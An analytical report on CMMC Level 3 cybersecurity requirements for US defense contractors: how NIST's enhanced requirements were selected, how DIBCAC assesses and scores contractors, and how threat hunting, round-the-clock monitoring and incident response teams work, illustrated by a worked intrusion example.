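The omissions fall unevenly across NIST's three strategies. The department dropped all five requirements that NIST labeled only as resiliency. It kept two other resiliency requirements, for isolation and for the trusted store of components, but both also count as penetration-resistant architecture. None of the selected requirements is meant to redirect the attacker, because only the diversity and deception requirements had that label and the department dropped them. This selection is hard to reconcile with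 NIST's advice to seek balance.

Level 3 omits continual monitoring, which NIST classified under resiliency, but it does require a security operations center, whose main purpose is to monitor systems and respond to what it finds. A contractor with a working center would therefore do much of what the omitted requirement covers, so the loss of resiliency is somewhat smaller than it appears from the labels.

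Omitting periodic refresh is more serious. Under that requirement, the contractor reinstalls selected systems from clean copies on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects an intrusion. Ross and colleagues pointed out that this works without first determining whether an attacker has compromised the system, which can be difficult. Level 3 requires a trusted store from which a contractor could reinstall its systems, but doesn't require it to do so on a schedule. Its requirement to remove or quarantine components applies only after automated tools find something misconfigured or unauthorized. If Ross and colleagues are right that some attacks are undetectable, an intruder the tools don't detect could remain much longer under Level 3 than under NIST's full list.

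NIST presents dual authorization mainly as a defense against dishonest insiders, but it would also have helped against outsiders. An attacker who had taken over one administrator's account would still have needed a second person's approval for the covered operations.

The Defense Department's 2024 rule listed general aims for the revised program, including enforcing security standards that meet evolving threats and ensuring accountability "while minimizing barriers to compliance". These aims are in tension, and they could justify choosing fewer than 35 requirements, but they don't explain why the department kept penetration testing and dropped periodic refresh.

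NIST's discussion suggests practical reasons for some of the omissions, although the department may have had others. Smaller organizations may find it impractical to maintain diverse systems. Moving functions around makes work for the defenders as well as the attacker, since both have to keep track of a changing system. Mathematical proof of correctness takes so long that makers of commercial operating systems generally don't use it. If a contractor plants false drawings to deceive a thief, its own engineers might come across them, so NIST wants the contractor to coordinate such disinformation with the agency and have a plan to limit exposure.

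The Defense Department may also have favored requirements that are easier to assess. An assessor can check whether a contractor trained its staff this year, but would find it harder to judge whether the contractor's operations are unpredictable enough.

The department left out the requirement to remove old CUI, and neither practicality nor ease of assessment obviously explains why. An intruder cannot steal files that a contractor has already deleted, and an assessor could ask to see records of the contractor's reviews of stored files. NIST recognized that contractors must keep some records, but suggested storing those offline if nobody needs them for current work. For a company that has made missile parts for twenty years, deleting old files or moving them offline might protect more drawings than some of the requirements the department adopted.

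### Revision 3 and the edition that the rule still uses

NIST replaced the 2021 edition on 13 May 2026. Ross and colleagues had published a final draft in September 2025 and accepted comments until 16 January 2026. The new edition directly replaces the original but is called Revision 3. NIST explained this as a one-time change to match the numbering of SP 800-171, whose third revision was already out.

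The structure now follows that revision too, with the same families of requirements and closer ties to the source controls in SP 800-53. NIST says it expanded the requirements on access control, network segmentation, asset management and supply-chain security. It also made new mappings between the requirements, the protection strategies and the effects on the attacker, so the reorganized document keeps the idea of choosing defenses by their effect on an attacker.

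In Revision 3, Ross and colleagues added the integrity and availability of CUI to the abstract. The 2021 abstract mentioned only confidentiality, but the requirements in that edition already covered all three, so the change mostly removes an inconsistency.

The growth in the number of requirements is probably more important for contractors. The *NIST SP 800-172 Compliance Resource Center*, published by ComplianceForge, which sells compliance documents, counts 115 in the new edition. NIST's announcement gives no total. If the vendor's count is right, the catalogue has more than tripled, but the amount of work may not have grown by as much. In the 2021 edition, a single requirement could combine several controls from SP 800-53. Dual authorization drew on five, and information flow control on seven. If Revision 3 gives more of these controls their own requirements, the total would rise even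 where the duties stayed the same.

NIST's new edition of SP 800-172 did not automatically change Level 3, because the program rule incorporates the February 2021 edition by name, along with the assessment procedures that NIST published for it in March 2022. The eCFR still listed both documents on 8 June 2026, almost four weeks after NIST had superseded the February 2021 edition.

The Department of Defense said in 2024 that it would update CMMC for new standards and threats through rulemaking. To adopt Revision 3, it would have to select requirements again from a larger catalogue, set values for any new parameters and amend the regulation. The suspension of Level 3 in July 2026 made adoption less urgent.

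The law firm Wiley's alert *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026) urged contractors to identify their CUI and plan for the new controls even before the department adopts them. Identifying CUI is sensible under either edition, but planning for the new controls is harder because a contractor can't know which of the new requirements the department will choose or what values it will set. A company that rebuilt its security around Revision 3 would still have to show assessors that it met the 24 requirements from 2021 if the department resumed Level 3 under the existing rule.

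## How government assessors carry out a Level 3 assessment

Section 170.18 of the program rule, in the eCFR text of 8 June 2026, sets out how DIBCAC assesses a contractor against the 24 requirements. Level 3 is suspended, but these steps would apply if the department resumed it unchanged.

### Before DIBCAC arrives

A contractor bidding for a contract that requires Level 3, such as a prime that holds the drawings for a whole missile, first needs a final Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO. A company can pass Level 2 conditionally with a score as low as 88 out of 110 if the gaps are minor, but it must close every gap and reach 110 before DIBCAC will start the Level 3 assessment.

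Contractors did not need a C3PAO assessment for Level 2 if DIBCAC had assessed them against SP 800-171, with a perfect score, before the program rule took effect in December 2024. The department gave them final Level 2 status for three years from the original assessment, so the last of these statuses will expire by December 2027.

The pool of possible applicants was small. In February 2026 there were 896 final Level 2 certificates, 36 conditional ones and 110 assessments in progress, according to Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* (2026), a consultancy's account of a program briefing. The department had expected about 8,350 companies to need a Level 2 certificate.

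The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that the department had not documented what it would do if there were too few private assessors. Officials pointed out that department leaders could waive the requirements, but GAO replied that waivers would not fix the underlying problem and that frequent use could undermine the program. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks. A shortage of private assessors would also delay Level 3 assessments, even if DIBCAC had enough staff, because nobody can apply without the Level 2 certificate.

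A contractor applies by sending DIBCAC an email that includes the identifier of its Level 2 assessment. DIBCAC confirms the contractor's status and then contacts it to schedule the assessment. Section 170.18 sets no deadline for these steps, which could matter a good deal to a company with a bid due, because the department cannot award it the contract until it holds at least a conditional Level 3 status.

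### Which systems the assessors look at

The scope of an assessment is the set of equipment and services that the assessors will check. The contractor lists them in an inventory, describes them in its system security plan and marks them on a network diagram. The Level 3 scope must be the same as the Level 2 scope or a part of it. The prime contractor could therefore hold a Level 2 certificate for its whole engineering network and seek Level 3 only for an enclave that contains the missile drawings.

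Inside that boundary, Level 3 assessors look harder at some equipment than the C3PAO did:

| Equipment | What Level 2 assessors check | What Level 3 assessors check |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that hold or process CUI | All 110 basic requirements | All 24 enhanced requirements, with limited checks of the 110 |
| Computers that could hold CUI but that company policy keeps free of it | The documentation, with limited checks if it raises questions | The same as computers that hold CUI |
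| Equipment that protects the others, such as firewalls | The basic requirements relevant to its function | The enhanced requirements relevant to its function, with limited checks of the 110 |
| Specialized equipment, such as factory machines and test equipment | The security plan only | All 24, with limited checks of the 110 |
| Equipment that cannot hold CUI and protects nothing that does | Nothing | Nothing |

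The second row might cover a manager's laptop on the same network as the drawings. If company policy forbids the manager to open them, a C3PAO may accept the policy and check no further, but DIBCAC assesses the laptop as if the drawings were on it. This seems right for Level 3, since the policy would not stop an intruder using the laptop from opening the drawings.

The change is larger for factory machines. A milling machine that a C3PAO barely considered now has to meet the enhanced requirements, although another device may help it do so. For example, a gateway computer in front of the machine could check the identity of anything that tries to connect.

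A computer used to view drawings is outside the assessment boundary at both Level 2 and Level 3 if it only displays a remote desktop and the contractor has configured it to exchange nothing but keystrokes, mouse movements and the picture on the screen. An attacker who controlled that computer could still copy any drawing shown on the screen.

Contractors can also use outside providers, but a cloud service that stores CUI must meet the government's FedRAMP Moderate security baseline or its equivalent. The 24 requirements still apply to CUI stored there, and the contractor must provide documents showing which requirements the provider handles. If another outside firm handles CUI for the contractor, DIBCAC assesses that firm's services along with the contractor's own.

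Subcontractors are a bigger gap. When a prime contract requires Level 3, a subcontractor that receives CUI needs only a Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO, unless the department gives other guidance. The heat-treatment firm could therefore hold the same drawing as the prime contractor without meeting any of the 24 enhanced requirements.

### Examining, interviewing and testing

DIBCAC works from two NIST documents, SP 800-171A for the basic requirements and SP 800-172A for the enhanced ones. Both use the same three methods. Assessors examine things, for example by reading a policy, going through logs or watching staff do a task. They also interview the people responsible, and they test mechanisms by operating them and comparing the actual results with the expected ones. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Defense Companies Accelerate CMMC Level 2 Certifications as DoW Continues Three-Year Rollout*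 describes the same combination for private assessments.

For example, Level 3 requires contractors to block unknown devices from connecting to their systems. An assessor could examine the list of approved devices and ask the network administrator what happened the last time an unknown one appeared. The assessor could also plug in an unapproved laptop, which might connect even if the contractor has a good policy and the administrator explains it well.

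NIST doesn't expect assessors to use every method on every point, and section 170.18 sets no minimum number of machines to test or people to interview, so DIBCAC largely decides how deeply to look. An assessor who plugs a laptop into one network socket learns much less than one who tries twenty, but both might record the same finding.

The definition of DIBCAC's older "High" assessments against SP 800-171 gives some idea of how it works. Assessors review the contractor's self-assessment and documents, have the contractor demonstrate that its systems work as its security plan describes, and discuss anything unclear. DelRosso, DIBCAC's director, described a similar approach to unfamiliar technology in Federal News Network's *Risk & Compliance Exchange 2026* (2026). He said assessors start from the requirement and its objectives, then work out how the product meets them "through discussion or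 demonstrations with the contractors". This is practical, since no assessor can know every product, but it means the contractor often chooses what the assessor sees. These methods also may not show whether a defense would stop a skilled attacker.

NIST replaced the assessment procedures in May 2026, on the same day it replaced the catalogue. *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) is the new edition and accompanies Revision 3 of SP 800-172. NIST has also released the procedures as data files, including one in OSCAL, a format that compliance software can load directly. If the files and the PDF disagree, the PDF is authoritative.

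None of this changes a Level 3 assessment yet, because the program rule still names the edition of March 2022.

### How a requirement becomes "met"

NIST breaks each requirement into separate statements called assessment objectives. The requirement is met only if the assessor finds that every applicable objective is satisfied. Otherwise, the assessor marks it "not met" and must write down why the evidence fell short.

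The requirement to train staff on advanced attackers covers both the schedule and the content of the training, so a contractor that trained everyone on time with three-year-old material would get no credit for it. The evidence must also be final, so a draft policy doesn't count even if the staff already follow it.

The rule is more lenient in some other ways. An objective that doesn't apply to the contractor counts as met. A requirement affected by a temporary deficiency also counts as met. A temporary deficiency is a fixable problem that arises after the contractor has put the defense in place, typically when a security patch leaves it running a version of its encryption software that the government has not yet validated. The contractor must record the problem in an operational plan and show progress on fixing it, but there is no standard deadline.

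An enduring exception covers equipment that cannot feasibly comply, such as test equipment and factory systems. If the contractor describes the exception and any mitigations in its security plan, the assessor must score it as met.

This takes away some of what Level 3 seemed to add for factory machines. DIBCAC has to assess the old milling machine against all 24 requirements, but the contractor can declare an enduring exception for those the machine cannot meet. The rule doesn't say how good the mitigations must be, so much depends on how willing the assessors are to dispute a contractor's claim that compliance isn't feasible.

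### Scoring and the 180-day limit

Each of the 24 requirements is worth one point. A contractor that meets them all gets a final Level 3 status. One that falls short can get a conditional status if it passes two tests. It must have at least 80% of the points, which works out at 19.2 and so means 20 requirements in practice. It must also have met all seven of the requirements that the rule does not allow a contractor to defer:

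- the security operations center (3.6.1e)
- the incident response team (3.6.2e)
- the use of threat intelligence in assessing risk (3.11.1e)
- the record of the chosen security solution and the reasons for it (3.11.4e)
- assessing, responding to and monitoring supply-chain risks (3.11.6e)
- the plan for managing those risks (3.11.7e)
- the protection or separation of specialized equipment (3.14.3e)

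Some worked cases show how the tests interact:

| Requirements met | What is missing | Share of points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Nothing | 100% | Final status |
| 21 | Three that the contractor may defer | 87.5% | Conditional status |
| 20 | Four that the contractor may defer | 83.3% | Conditional status |
| 19 | Five that the contractor may defer | 79.2% | No status |
| 22 | The security operations center and one other | 91.7% | No status |
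| 23 | The supply-chain plan | 95.8% | No status |

The list produces odd results. Threat hunting, penetration testing, isolation and cryptographic authentication between systems can all be deferred, and a contractor could lack all four and still score 20. Conditional status is enough to win a contract, so this contractor could start work on a critical program without any of these defenses. A competitor that had all four but had not written its supply-chain plan would not receive even conditional status.

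Section 170.21 contains the list but doesn't explain the choice. A security operations center is hard to build in six months, so it makes sense to insist on it from the start. But a contractor could presumably write a plan much faster than it could isolate a network. The department may have wanted evidence that a contractor had thought about its risks before relying on its promises about the rest.

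Level 2 requirements are worth one, three or five points depending on how much harm a gap could do, and a contractor can generally defer only the one-point ones. Level 3 gives all 24 requirements equal weight, so only the list of seven distinguishes the more important ones.

After a conditional pass, the contractor has 180 days to complete its plan of action. Within the same 180 days, DIBCAC must also carry out a closeout assessment, which covers only the unmet requirements, and post the result, so the contractor has less than 180 days to finish its work. If the prime contractor received its conditional status on 1 March, the limit would fall on 28 August. Read literally, the rule would make the status expire on that date even if the contractor had fixed everything in July and DIBCAC could not send a team until September.

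When a conditional status expires, the contractor can't win further Level 3 contracts for that system until it earns a new status. The department can also apply the usual contractual remedies to work already under way.

### Rechecks and disputes

DIBCAC may check any of the 110 basic requirements on any equipment in scope, even though a C3PAO has already found them met. The rule provides for these checks particularly where equipment is treated more strictly than it was at Level 2, as the laptop and the milling machine are. If an assessor finds a basic requirement unmet, DIBCAC can pause the assessment while the contractor fixes it, put the assessment on hold, or end it immediately. The rule doesn't specify which failures lead to which response, so one unmet basic requirement could stop a contractor that would have met all 24 enhanced requirements.

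According to DelRosso, the basic requirements that contractors struggle with most are multifactor authentication (requiring more than a password to log in) and encryption that meets FIPS, the federal standard. He based this on DIBCAC's years of SP 800-171 assessments, as there was hardly any Level 3 experience. He told Federal News Network that encryption is difficult because it depends on the contractor's suppliers. The contractor has to replace any product that doesn't support the standard. Switching on the approved mode in a product that does support it can break other things, so the contractor has to test everything again. A C3PAO should have caught either problem before Level 3, but a limited check might still find it on equipment that the C3PAO did not assess fully.

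A contractor that disagrees with a finding can offer more evidence during the assessment and for 10 business days after its active phase. DIBCAC may then reconsider the requirement if it has not delivered its final report and the new evidence does not materially affect requirements it has already assessed. This helps when the defense was in place but the contractor brought the wrong document.

Otherwise, the contractor has 21 days to appeal in writing, naming the disputed requirements and giving its reasons. A quality assurance team within DIBCAC replies or asks for more documents. The rule describes no further appeal outside DIBCAC, which is the only organization that can certify a contractor at Level 3. It also disclaims any right that a company could enforce against the government in court.

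### The certificate and the next three years

DIBCAC records the result for every objective in eMASS, a government database that passes the contractor's status to the Supplier Performance Risk System. DIBCAC also issues the certificate.

The contractor must keep the evidence for six years. Before storing it, the contractor runs each file through a hashing algorithm, which produces a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The assessors upload these strings to the database. If investigators later suspect fraud, they can use the strings to check whether the contractor's files are the ones it used as evidence.

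The company's senior official affirms compliance in the Supplier Performance Risk System after the assessment, after any closeout, and then every year. Level 3 contractors must also affirm Level 2 compliance separately each year, because the C3PAO and DIBCAC checked different requirements.

Each certificate lasts three years, including any time spent on a conditional status, so a contractor gains no extra time by passing conditionally first. The Level 2 certificate usually expires first because it is earned first. If the prime contractor earned Level 2 in January 2027 and Level 3 that October, it would need a new C3PAO assessment by January 2030, nine months before its Level 3 certificate was due for renewal.

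Before renewal, DIBCAC can return if the department has reason to doubt the contractor's status. That reason could be a report from the accreditation body, a C3PAO or anyone else who knows how the company handles security, including an employee. DIBCAC's findings override the certificate if they show that the contractor has let its defenses lapse. If no one raises a concern, the rule requires no outside check until renewal, and the department relies on the company official's yearly affirmation.

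### DIBCAC's record so far

DIBCAC has long experience with the basic requirements and very little with the enhanced ones. In May 2026, DelRosso told Federal News Network that requests for Level 3 assessments had started to arrive, 18 months before Level 3 was due to become a regular condition of award. He said "quite a few companies" suspected they would need it and wanted to be ready. DIBCAC had scheduled a few assessments for the near future, and he welcomed the chance to test its procedures before demand rose. These assessments were probably the closest thing to a pilot. There seems to be no public count of Level 3 certificates and no published results from these assessments.

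DelRosso said DIBCAC could do the work but gave no staff numbers. Its assessors have other duties, including checking the security of the hundreds of C3PAOs the program needs. DIBCAC has also been preparing for a possible move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171, which would mean retraining its staff.

The training week in April 2026 aimed mainly to ensure that a contractor would get the same assessment from any team. Szoke reported that large cloud companies briefed the assessors on their services and answered questions that come up in assessments. This probably helps assessors ask better questions about cloud systems, though the information came from the companies that sell them. Consistency alone is also not enough, because well-coordinated teams could all overlook the same weakness.

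The suspension in July cut this short. *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program* (2026), by the law firm Taft, concluded that only Level 3 assessments already scheduled were likely to go ahead, but didn't say whether any had. There seem to be no public reports of a Level 3 assessment after July. The Department of War said that "select government-led assessments" would continue, but these check compliance with the basic requirements.

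Some suppliers may still need a certificate. The shipbuilder HII wanted Level 3 from suppliers by the end of 2026, a year ahead of the government's schedule, according to ISI Defense's *Prime Contractor CMMC Requirements*, a vendor's list. Taft pointed out that the suspension covers only requirements the department imposes, and advised prime contractors to check whether their subcontracts require more. If HII has kept its deadline, a supplier without a certificate could be unable to meet it, because only DIBCAC can issue one and it may not be scheduling new assessments.

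## Threat hunting, round-the-clock monitoring and response teams

Six of the 24 enhanced requirements deal with an intruder who is already inside a contractor's systems. They require the contractor to collect information about attackers, search its systems for them, monitor those systems around the clock, and keep a team ready to respond.

The security operations center (SOC) monitors the network around the clock and relies heavily on automatic alarms. Threat hunters assume that the alarms have missed an attacker, even without any sign of one. Maxam and Davis (2024), in *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes*, compare the SOC to the guards at the gate of a military camp and the hunters to patrols inside it.

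### How a hunt works

Suppose a state-backed group has stolen a network administrator's password at the prime contractor with the missile drawings. The group logs in as the administrator and, instead of installing malicious software, uses the remote-control and file-compression tools that come with the operating system. No alarm goes off, because an authorized person seems to be using authorized tools.

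A hunt usually starts with a hypothesis, a specific guess about what an intruder might have done. Maxam and Davis give the example of an APT that uses a known software flaw to take over a VPN server, which staff use to connect from outside, and then moves to the domain controller, the computer that checks everyone's login.

The prime contractor's hunters start with a threat intelligence report on how one group attacked other companies. The group steals administrators' passwords, connects to file servers at night and packs the files into an archive before sending them out. From this, the hunters form the hypothesis that someone is using an administrator's account to reach the drawing servers from a computer that administrators don't normally use. They can test it because every login leaves a record.

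Next, the hunters decide which records they need. The domain controller logs who logged in, when, and from which computer. The drawing servers can log which programs each account ran, and the firewall logs how much data left the network. MITRE (2021), a nonprofit that does research for the US government, advises system owners to set up sensors that collect such data continuously. The hunters find that one drawing server does not record which programs run, so they turn that logging on. MITRE's *Active Defense Capability Set Technical Manual* puts closing such gaps in the data before writing and testing the searches.

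Then they work out what normal activity looks like. MITRE recommends doing this with the people who run the network, since harmless activity can also match a search. The contractor's five administrators use ten computers between them. In the past 60 days there were 4,000 administrator logins to the drawing servers, and 3,940 came from those ten computers. The backup software made 52 of the other 60, and an administrator remembers making six while repairing a computer in a conference room. The remaining two came from a computer in the purchasing department, at 2:10 and 2:40 on a Sunday morning.

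The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, recommends ranking what authorized accounts do and examining the outliers.

The server's log shows that the administrator's account compressed a folder of drawings at 2:14, while the real administrator was asleep, and the firewall recorded a large upload from the purchasing computer at 2:31. The hunters search the other servers for the same pattern and pass the case to the response team, which is responsible for removing the intruder.

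Finally, the hunters write a new alarm that alerts the SOC whenever an administrator's account reaches a drawing server from a computer outside the list of ten. They test it by imitating the intruder, and they ask administrators to announce repairs in advance so that the next one doesn't set it off. Intel 471, which sells threat intelligence, argues in its blog post *After the Hunt* (2020) that the long-term gain from a hunt is learning how the attacker got around the existing alarms. An intruder who noticed the new alarm could switch to one of the ten listed computers, and the hunters would then need a new hypothesis.

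Some teams also hunt without a hypothesis, looking for statistical oddities in the data. The government hunters Maxam and Davis interviewed did this, although most earlier writing recommended starting from a hypothesis, and some of it treated hunting without one as having no method. Hunting this way could have turned up the two Sunday logins even if nobody had published a report on the group, which makes it useful against a state that changes its methods.

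### The requirements on intelligence and hunting

Four requirements cover this work. The table summarizes them as they stand in the eCFR, including the values the Defense Department set, and gives the number of assessment objectives for each.

| No. | What the contractor must do | Values the department set | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.11.1e | Use threat intelligence in a risk assessment that guides the development of systems, security architecture, the choice of security products, monitoring, threat hunting, and response and recovery | At least open or commercial sources, plus any that the department provides | 6 |
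| 3.11.2e | Hunt for indicators of compromise, and detect, track and disrupt threats that evade existing controls | "On an on-going aperiodic basis or when indications warrant"; in "organizational systems" | 3 |
| 3.11.3e | Use advanced automation and analytics to help analysts predict and identify risks to the organization, its systems and their components | No blank to fill | 3 |
| 3.14.6e | Use outside information on threat indicators and effective countermeasures to guide intrusion detection and threat hunting | At least open or commercial sources, plus any that the department provides | 5 |

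An indicator of compromise is a trace that an intrusion leaves, such as a malicious file, an unexpected file change or unusual network traffic. Companies often exchange indicators as lists of file fingerprints and network addresses that a computer can search for.

Requirements 3.11.1e and 3.14.6e both concern threat intelligence but differ in how it is used. If a report describes a group that breaks in through a certain brand of VPN server, the contractor might replace the server or move its drawings to a separate network under 3.11.1e. Under 3.14.6e, it would load the addresses of the group's computers into its detection tools.

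The Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Guide* adds that one source of intelligence is not enough for 3.11.1e. Its example combines a commercial feed with two government feeds, including one from the department's Cyber Crime Center. Government feeds may contain indicators that a contractor cannot buy, because agencies sometimes release unclassified indicators derived from classified information. Feeds can be large, so someone has to identify the items relevant to the contractor.

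For 3.14.6e, the department suggests checking that the contractor can block a sample indicator, such as a network address, and can find sample indicators on a selection of its computers and in its stored logs. An assessor could learn a good deal from watching staff do this, but it only shows that they can find something when they already know what to look for.

The automation requirement exists because security tools produce more data than analysts can read. The department mentions systems that gather logs from many machines and systems that respond to alerts automatically, for example by making the firewall block an address. In its example, software opens every emailed link and attachment in an isolated test environment before the recipient sees it. The department warns that owning such tools "does not necessarily provide an advanced capability" and expects analysts to think critically about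 the results.

The timing in 3.11.2e has the same awkward "or" as the penetration-testing requirement. Read literally, it would let a contractor hunt only "when indications warrant", that is, after some sign of an intruder. This would defeat the purpose of hunting, which is to find intruders who leave no obvious sign. The department's guide describes hunting as a recurring activity without a predictable pattern, which is the better reading. But the guide also counts automatic log collection and alerts as the ongoing part, leaves the human part to an "as-needed or as-planned basis", and sets no minimum number of human hunts per year.

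### Two contractors that could both pass

For the hunting requirement, an assessor first confirms which systems the contractor searches. The requirement then has three objectives:

- The contractor has identified indicators of compromise.
- It hunts at irregular intervals, or when there are signs of trouble, to search its systems for those indicators.
- It hunts on the same basis to detect, track and disrupt threats that evade its existing defenses.

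Two invented contractors could offer the following evidence:

| Objective | Skilled team | Token program |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators identified | Lists from several feeds, plus descriptions of suspicious behavior, such as administrators logging in from unusual computers | A list of malicious files and addresses, downloaded from two feeds |
| Hunts to search for them | Four hunters test a new hypothesis every few weeks, and after any serious intelligence report | One IT administrator searches the logs for items on the list, on no fixed date |
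| Hunts to detect, track and disrupt threats | Reports on a dozen hunts, and the alarms that the hunters wrote afterward | A procedure for passing any match to the response team, and a folder of searches that found nothing |

Only the skilled team would have a good chance of finding the intruder with the administrator's password. That intruder used no malicious files, and if it worked through a new network address, nothing it did would match a list of known threats.

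A strict assessor might reject the token program on the third objective, arguing that a search for known files is unlikely to find threats that evade existing defenses. The contractor could reply that the department's own example uses such a search. In that example, the Cyber Crime Center sends out indicators from a recent attack on defense contractors. The hunters search their logs and find a match from three days earlier on a human resources computer. They quarantine the machine, copy its storage, check other systems and confirm that the attacker took nothing.

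Searches like this are quick and worthwhile, but they depend on another victim having already found the attack, so a contractor that is the first or only target gets no list to search with.

The department's guide also suggests that assessors consider questions that would distinguish the two contractors better, such as whether the hunters are qualified and whether they combine several events to recognize suspicious behavior. But the three objectives don't mention skill, depth or results.

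Maxam and Davis interviewed 11 threat hunters, team leads and managers from two organizations in the Department of Homeland Security. The two most common problems were building and maintaining automation, and assessing a hunter's expertise. A visiting assessor with many other requirements to check will probably find expertise even harder to judge.

Staff turnover makes this worse. Maxam and Davis report that security analysts commonly change jobs every two years. A Level 3 certificate lasts three years, so most of the team that was assessed may have left by renewal. Maxam and Davis recommend that new hunters apprentice with experienced ones, which would pass on some of the skill.

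### Watching around the clock

Ron Ross told NIST (2021) that adversaries attack "24 hours a day, 7 days a week". Requirement 3.6.1e requires the contractor's security operations center (SOC) to run around the clock too, with remote or on-call staff allowed. Its three objectives are that the contractor has a SOC, runs it on these terms, and maintains it. NIST's 2021 catalogue, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI*, lists the expected effects as detecting intrusions, shortening them and reducing the damage.

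Keeping one monitoring seat staffed around the clock takes five people in practice. The seat needs 8,760 hours of cover a year. If each person works 40 hours a week and is away for five weeks a year for holidays, sickness and training, they work 1,880 hours, so the seat needs about 4.7 people. Staffing two seats, so that nobody has to handle an intrusion alone, would take ten.

A large prime contractor can afford this, but a company with sixty employees would have to hire one more person for every six it already has. The allowance for on-call staff is therefore important, and the department's guide shows how a medium-sized company might use it. The company's SOC has been open 12 hours a day, five days a week, which leaves 108 hours a week uncovered. Instead of staffing those hours, it cuts back its active staff, hires consultants to be on call at all times and installs strong automatic alerting.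 Its policy requires two team members to connect remotely within 15 minutes of an alert.

Keeping two people on call for the 108 hours takes 216 hours of duty a week. If six people shared it, each would be on call for 36 hours a week on top of their normal work. This costs less than staffing two seats, but it is still a burden.

The fifteen minutes come from the example. The rule sets no response time, so a company could say that its SOC operates around the clock whether its analysts connect in fifteen minutes or an hour. At the prime contractor, the new alarm would go off at 2:10. Analysts who connected by 2:25 would have six minutes to stop the upload at 2:31, while analysts who took an hour would find the drawings gone.

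On-call staff also depend completely on the alarms. Before the hunters wrote the new alarm, the Sunday logins would not have woken anybody. An analyst at a desk that night might have noticed them in the logs, but could easily have missed them. On-call staffing is a reasonable compromise only if the company keeps improving its alarms, instead of installing a product and leaving the settings alone. The department's guide tells assessors to ask what triggers an alert when nobody is at the desk.

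### Hiring an outside firm

NIST and the Defense Department both allow a contractor to hire an outside company to run its SOC. Outsourcing is appealing because customers share the cost of staff. If a monitoring firm employs five people to keep one seat filled around the clock and divides their time among 20 customers, each customer pays for a quarter of a person. The firm also sees attacks on its other customers and can look for the same methods across all of them.

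However, an outside firm knows less about what is normal at each customer. Analysts inside the prime contractor could ask the administrator in person about the conference room, but a firm watching 20 companies might close the alert as a routine repair or send the customer too many questions. A contractor can reduce the problem by giving the firm a list of administrators' computers and keeping it up to date.

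There can also be gaps between the two companies' responsibilities. The department warns contractors that use a provider for threat-guided detection to define carefully who does what. For example, the monitoring firm might see an intrusion but have no authority to disconnect a computer, while the contractor's only manager with that authority is asleep. The intruder could then keep uploading data even though both companies had done their jobs.

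The monitoring firm is also a target. If it can connect to all its customers' networks, an attacker who breaks into the firm may be able to do the same.

Companies sell threat hunting as a service, but Maxam and Davis report that most private organizations that hunt use their own people, partly to protect privacy and intellectual property. Outside hunters start each job with little knowledge of the network, so they spend more time on planning. The government also sends its own hunting teams to some contractors' networks.

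### The response team

Requirement 3.6.2e calls for a cyber incident response team that the contractor can deploy within 24 hours. An assessor must find that the contractor has set up the team, maintains it and can deploy it in that time. NIST expects the team to include people who can analyze evidence and malicious software and run the affected systems. Members don't have to be full-time and may be part of the SOC.

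The prime contractor's team would start by copying the purchasing computer's storage before changing anything, and record who handled the copy in case investigators need it as evidence. It would then trace where else the intruder used the administrator's account. It would need to do this before it could confidently cut off the intruder's access, change the passwords and rebuild the affected machines from clean copies. If it reset one password but missed a second stolen account, the intruder would still be inside and would know that the contractor was looking.

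Waiting has a cost as well, because more drawings may leave while the team investigates. NIST doesn't set a rule for this choice.

According to the department's guide, a team can be "deployed" through a remote connection equivalent to sitting at the machine's keyboard, unless the system can't be reached that way. If a contractor keeps its most sensitive drawings on a physically isolated network at a distant plant, the team has to go there, and the 24 hours would have to include the journey.

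The deadline applies only to the start of the response, so a contractor could meet it with a team that needs three weeks to remove an intruder. A deadline for finishing would be hard to justify, since nobody knows at the beginning how far an intrusion extends, and it might encourage teams to declare success too early. Assessors could still look at how the team works. In the department's example, the team follows a written procedure for the type of incident and writes a report afterward, and another group rebuilds the system and checks that the same attack no longer works.

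### How long intruders stay and who finds them

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is present before anyone discovers it. Mandiant publishes the best-known figures, based on the targeted attacks it investigated. The median was 14 days in its 2025 cases, up from 11 in 2024. Fixed Intel, a security news site, gives medians of 10 days for 2023 and 146 for 2015, so the median fell by about 90% between 2015 and 2025 despite the recent rise.

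Better detection probably explains part of the long fall. But the mix of attackers matters too, because ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid. Mandiant's figures on who noticed the intrusion first show how often this happens:

| Who noticed first | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 43% | 34% | 15% |
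| The attacker, by telling the victim | 14% | 14% | 44% |

Victims found intruders themselves in just over half of the 2025 cases, which is an improvement. This took a median of nine days, against 25 when an outside party told them. This doesn't prove that internal monitoring saved 16 days, because careless intruders are easier for anyone to find and victims probably notice them first.

The median was much longer, at 122 days, both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans worked inside companies as IT staff. Intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted 393 days on average.

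Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, attributes this in *M-Trends 2026* to espionage groups targeting VPN servers, routers and similar equipment, which usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers. From there, the groups can intercept passwords and files in transit without touching the drawing server.

He also points out that many companies keep logs for only 90 days. The typical espionage victim discovers the intruder on day 122, when the logs from the first month, including the evidence of how the intruder got in, are already gone. In a 393-day case, about 300 days of logs are missing.

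This exposes a weakness in Level 3, since none of the 24 enhanced requirements says how long a contractor must keep its logs. The hunting requirement applies to "organizational systems", which should include routers and VPN servers. But the department's questions for assessors allow for documentation of systems the contractor has left out of its hunts. A contractor that left out its network equipment would not be hunting where Mandiant keeps finding spies.

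In espionage, the time to detection matters far more than the 24-hour response deadline, because an extra day adds less than 1% to a 122-day intrusion. Criminals move faster. Some groups break in and then hand their access to another group, and Mandiant found that the median time between break-in and handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A response team that arrives the next day may be too late to stop a gang from destroying backups.

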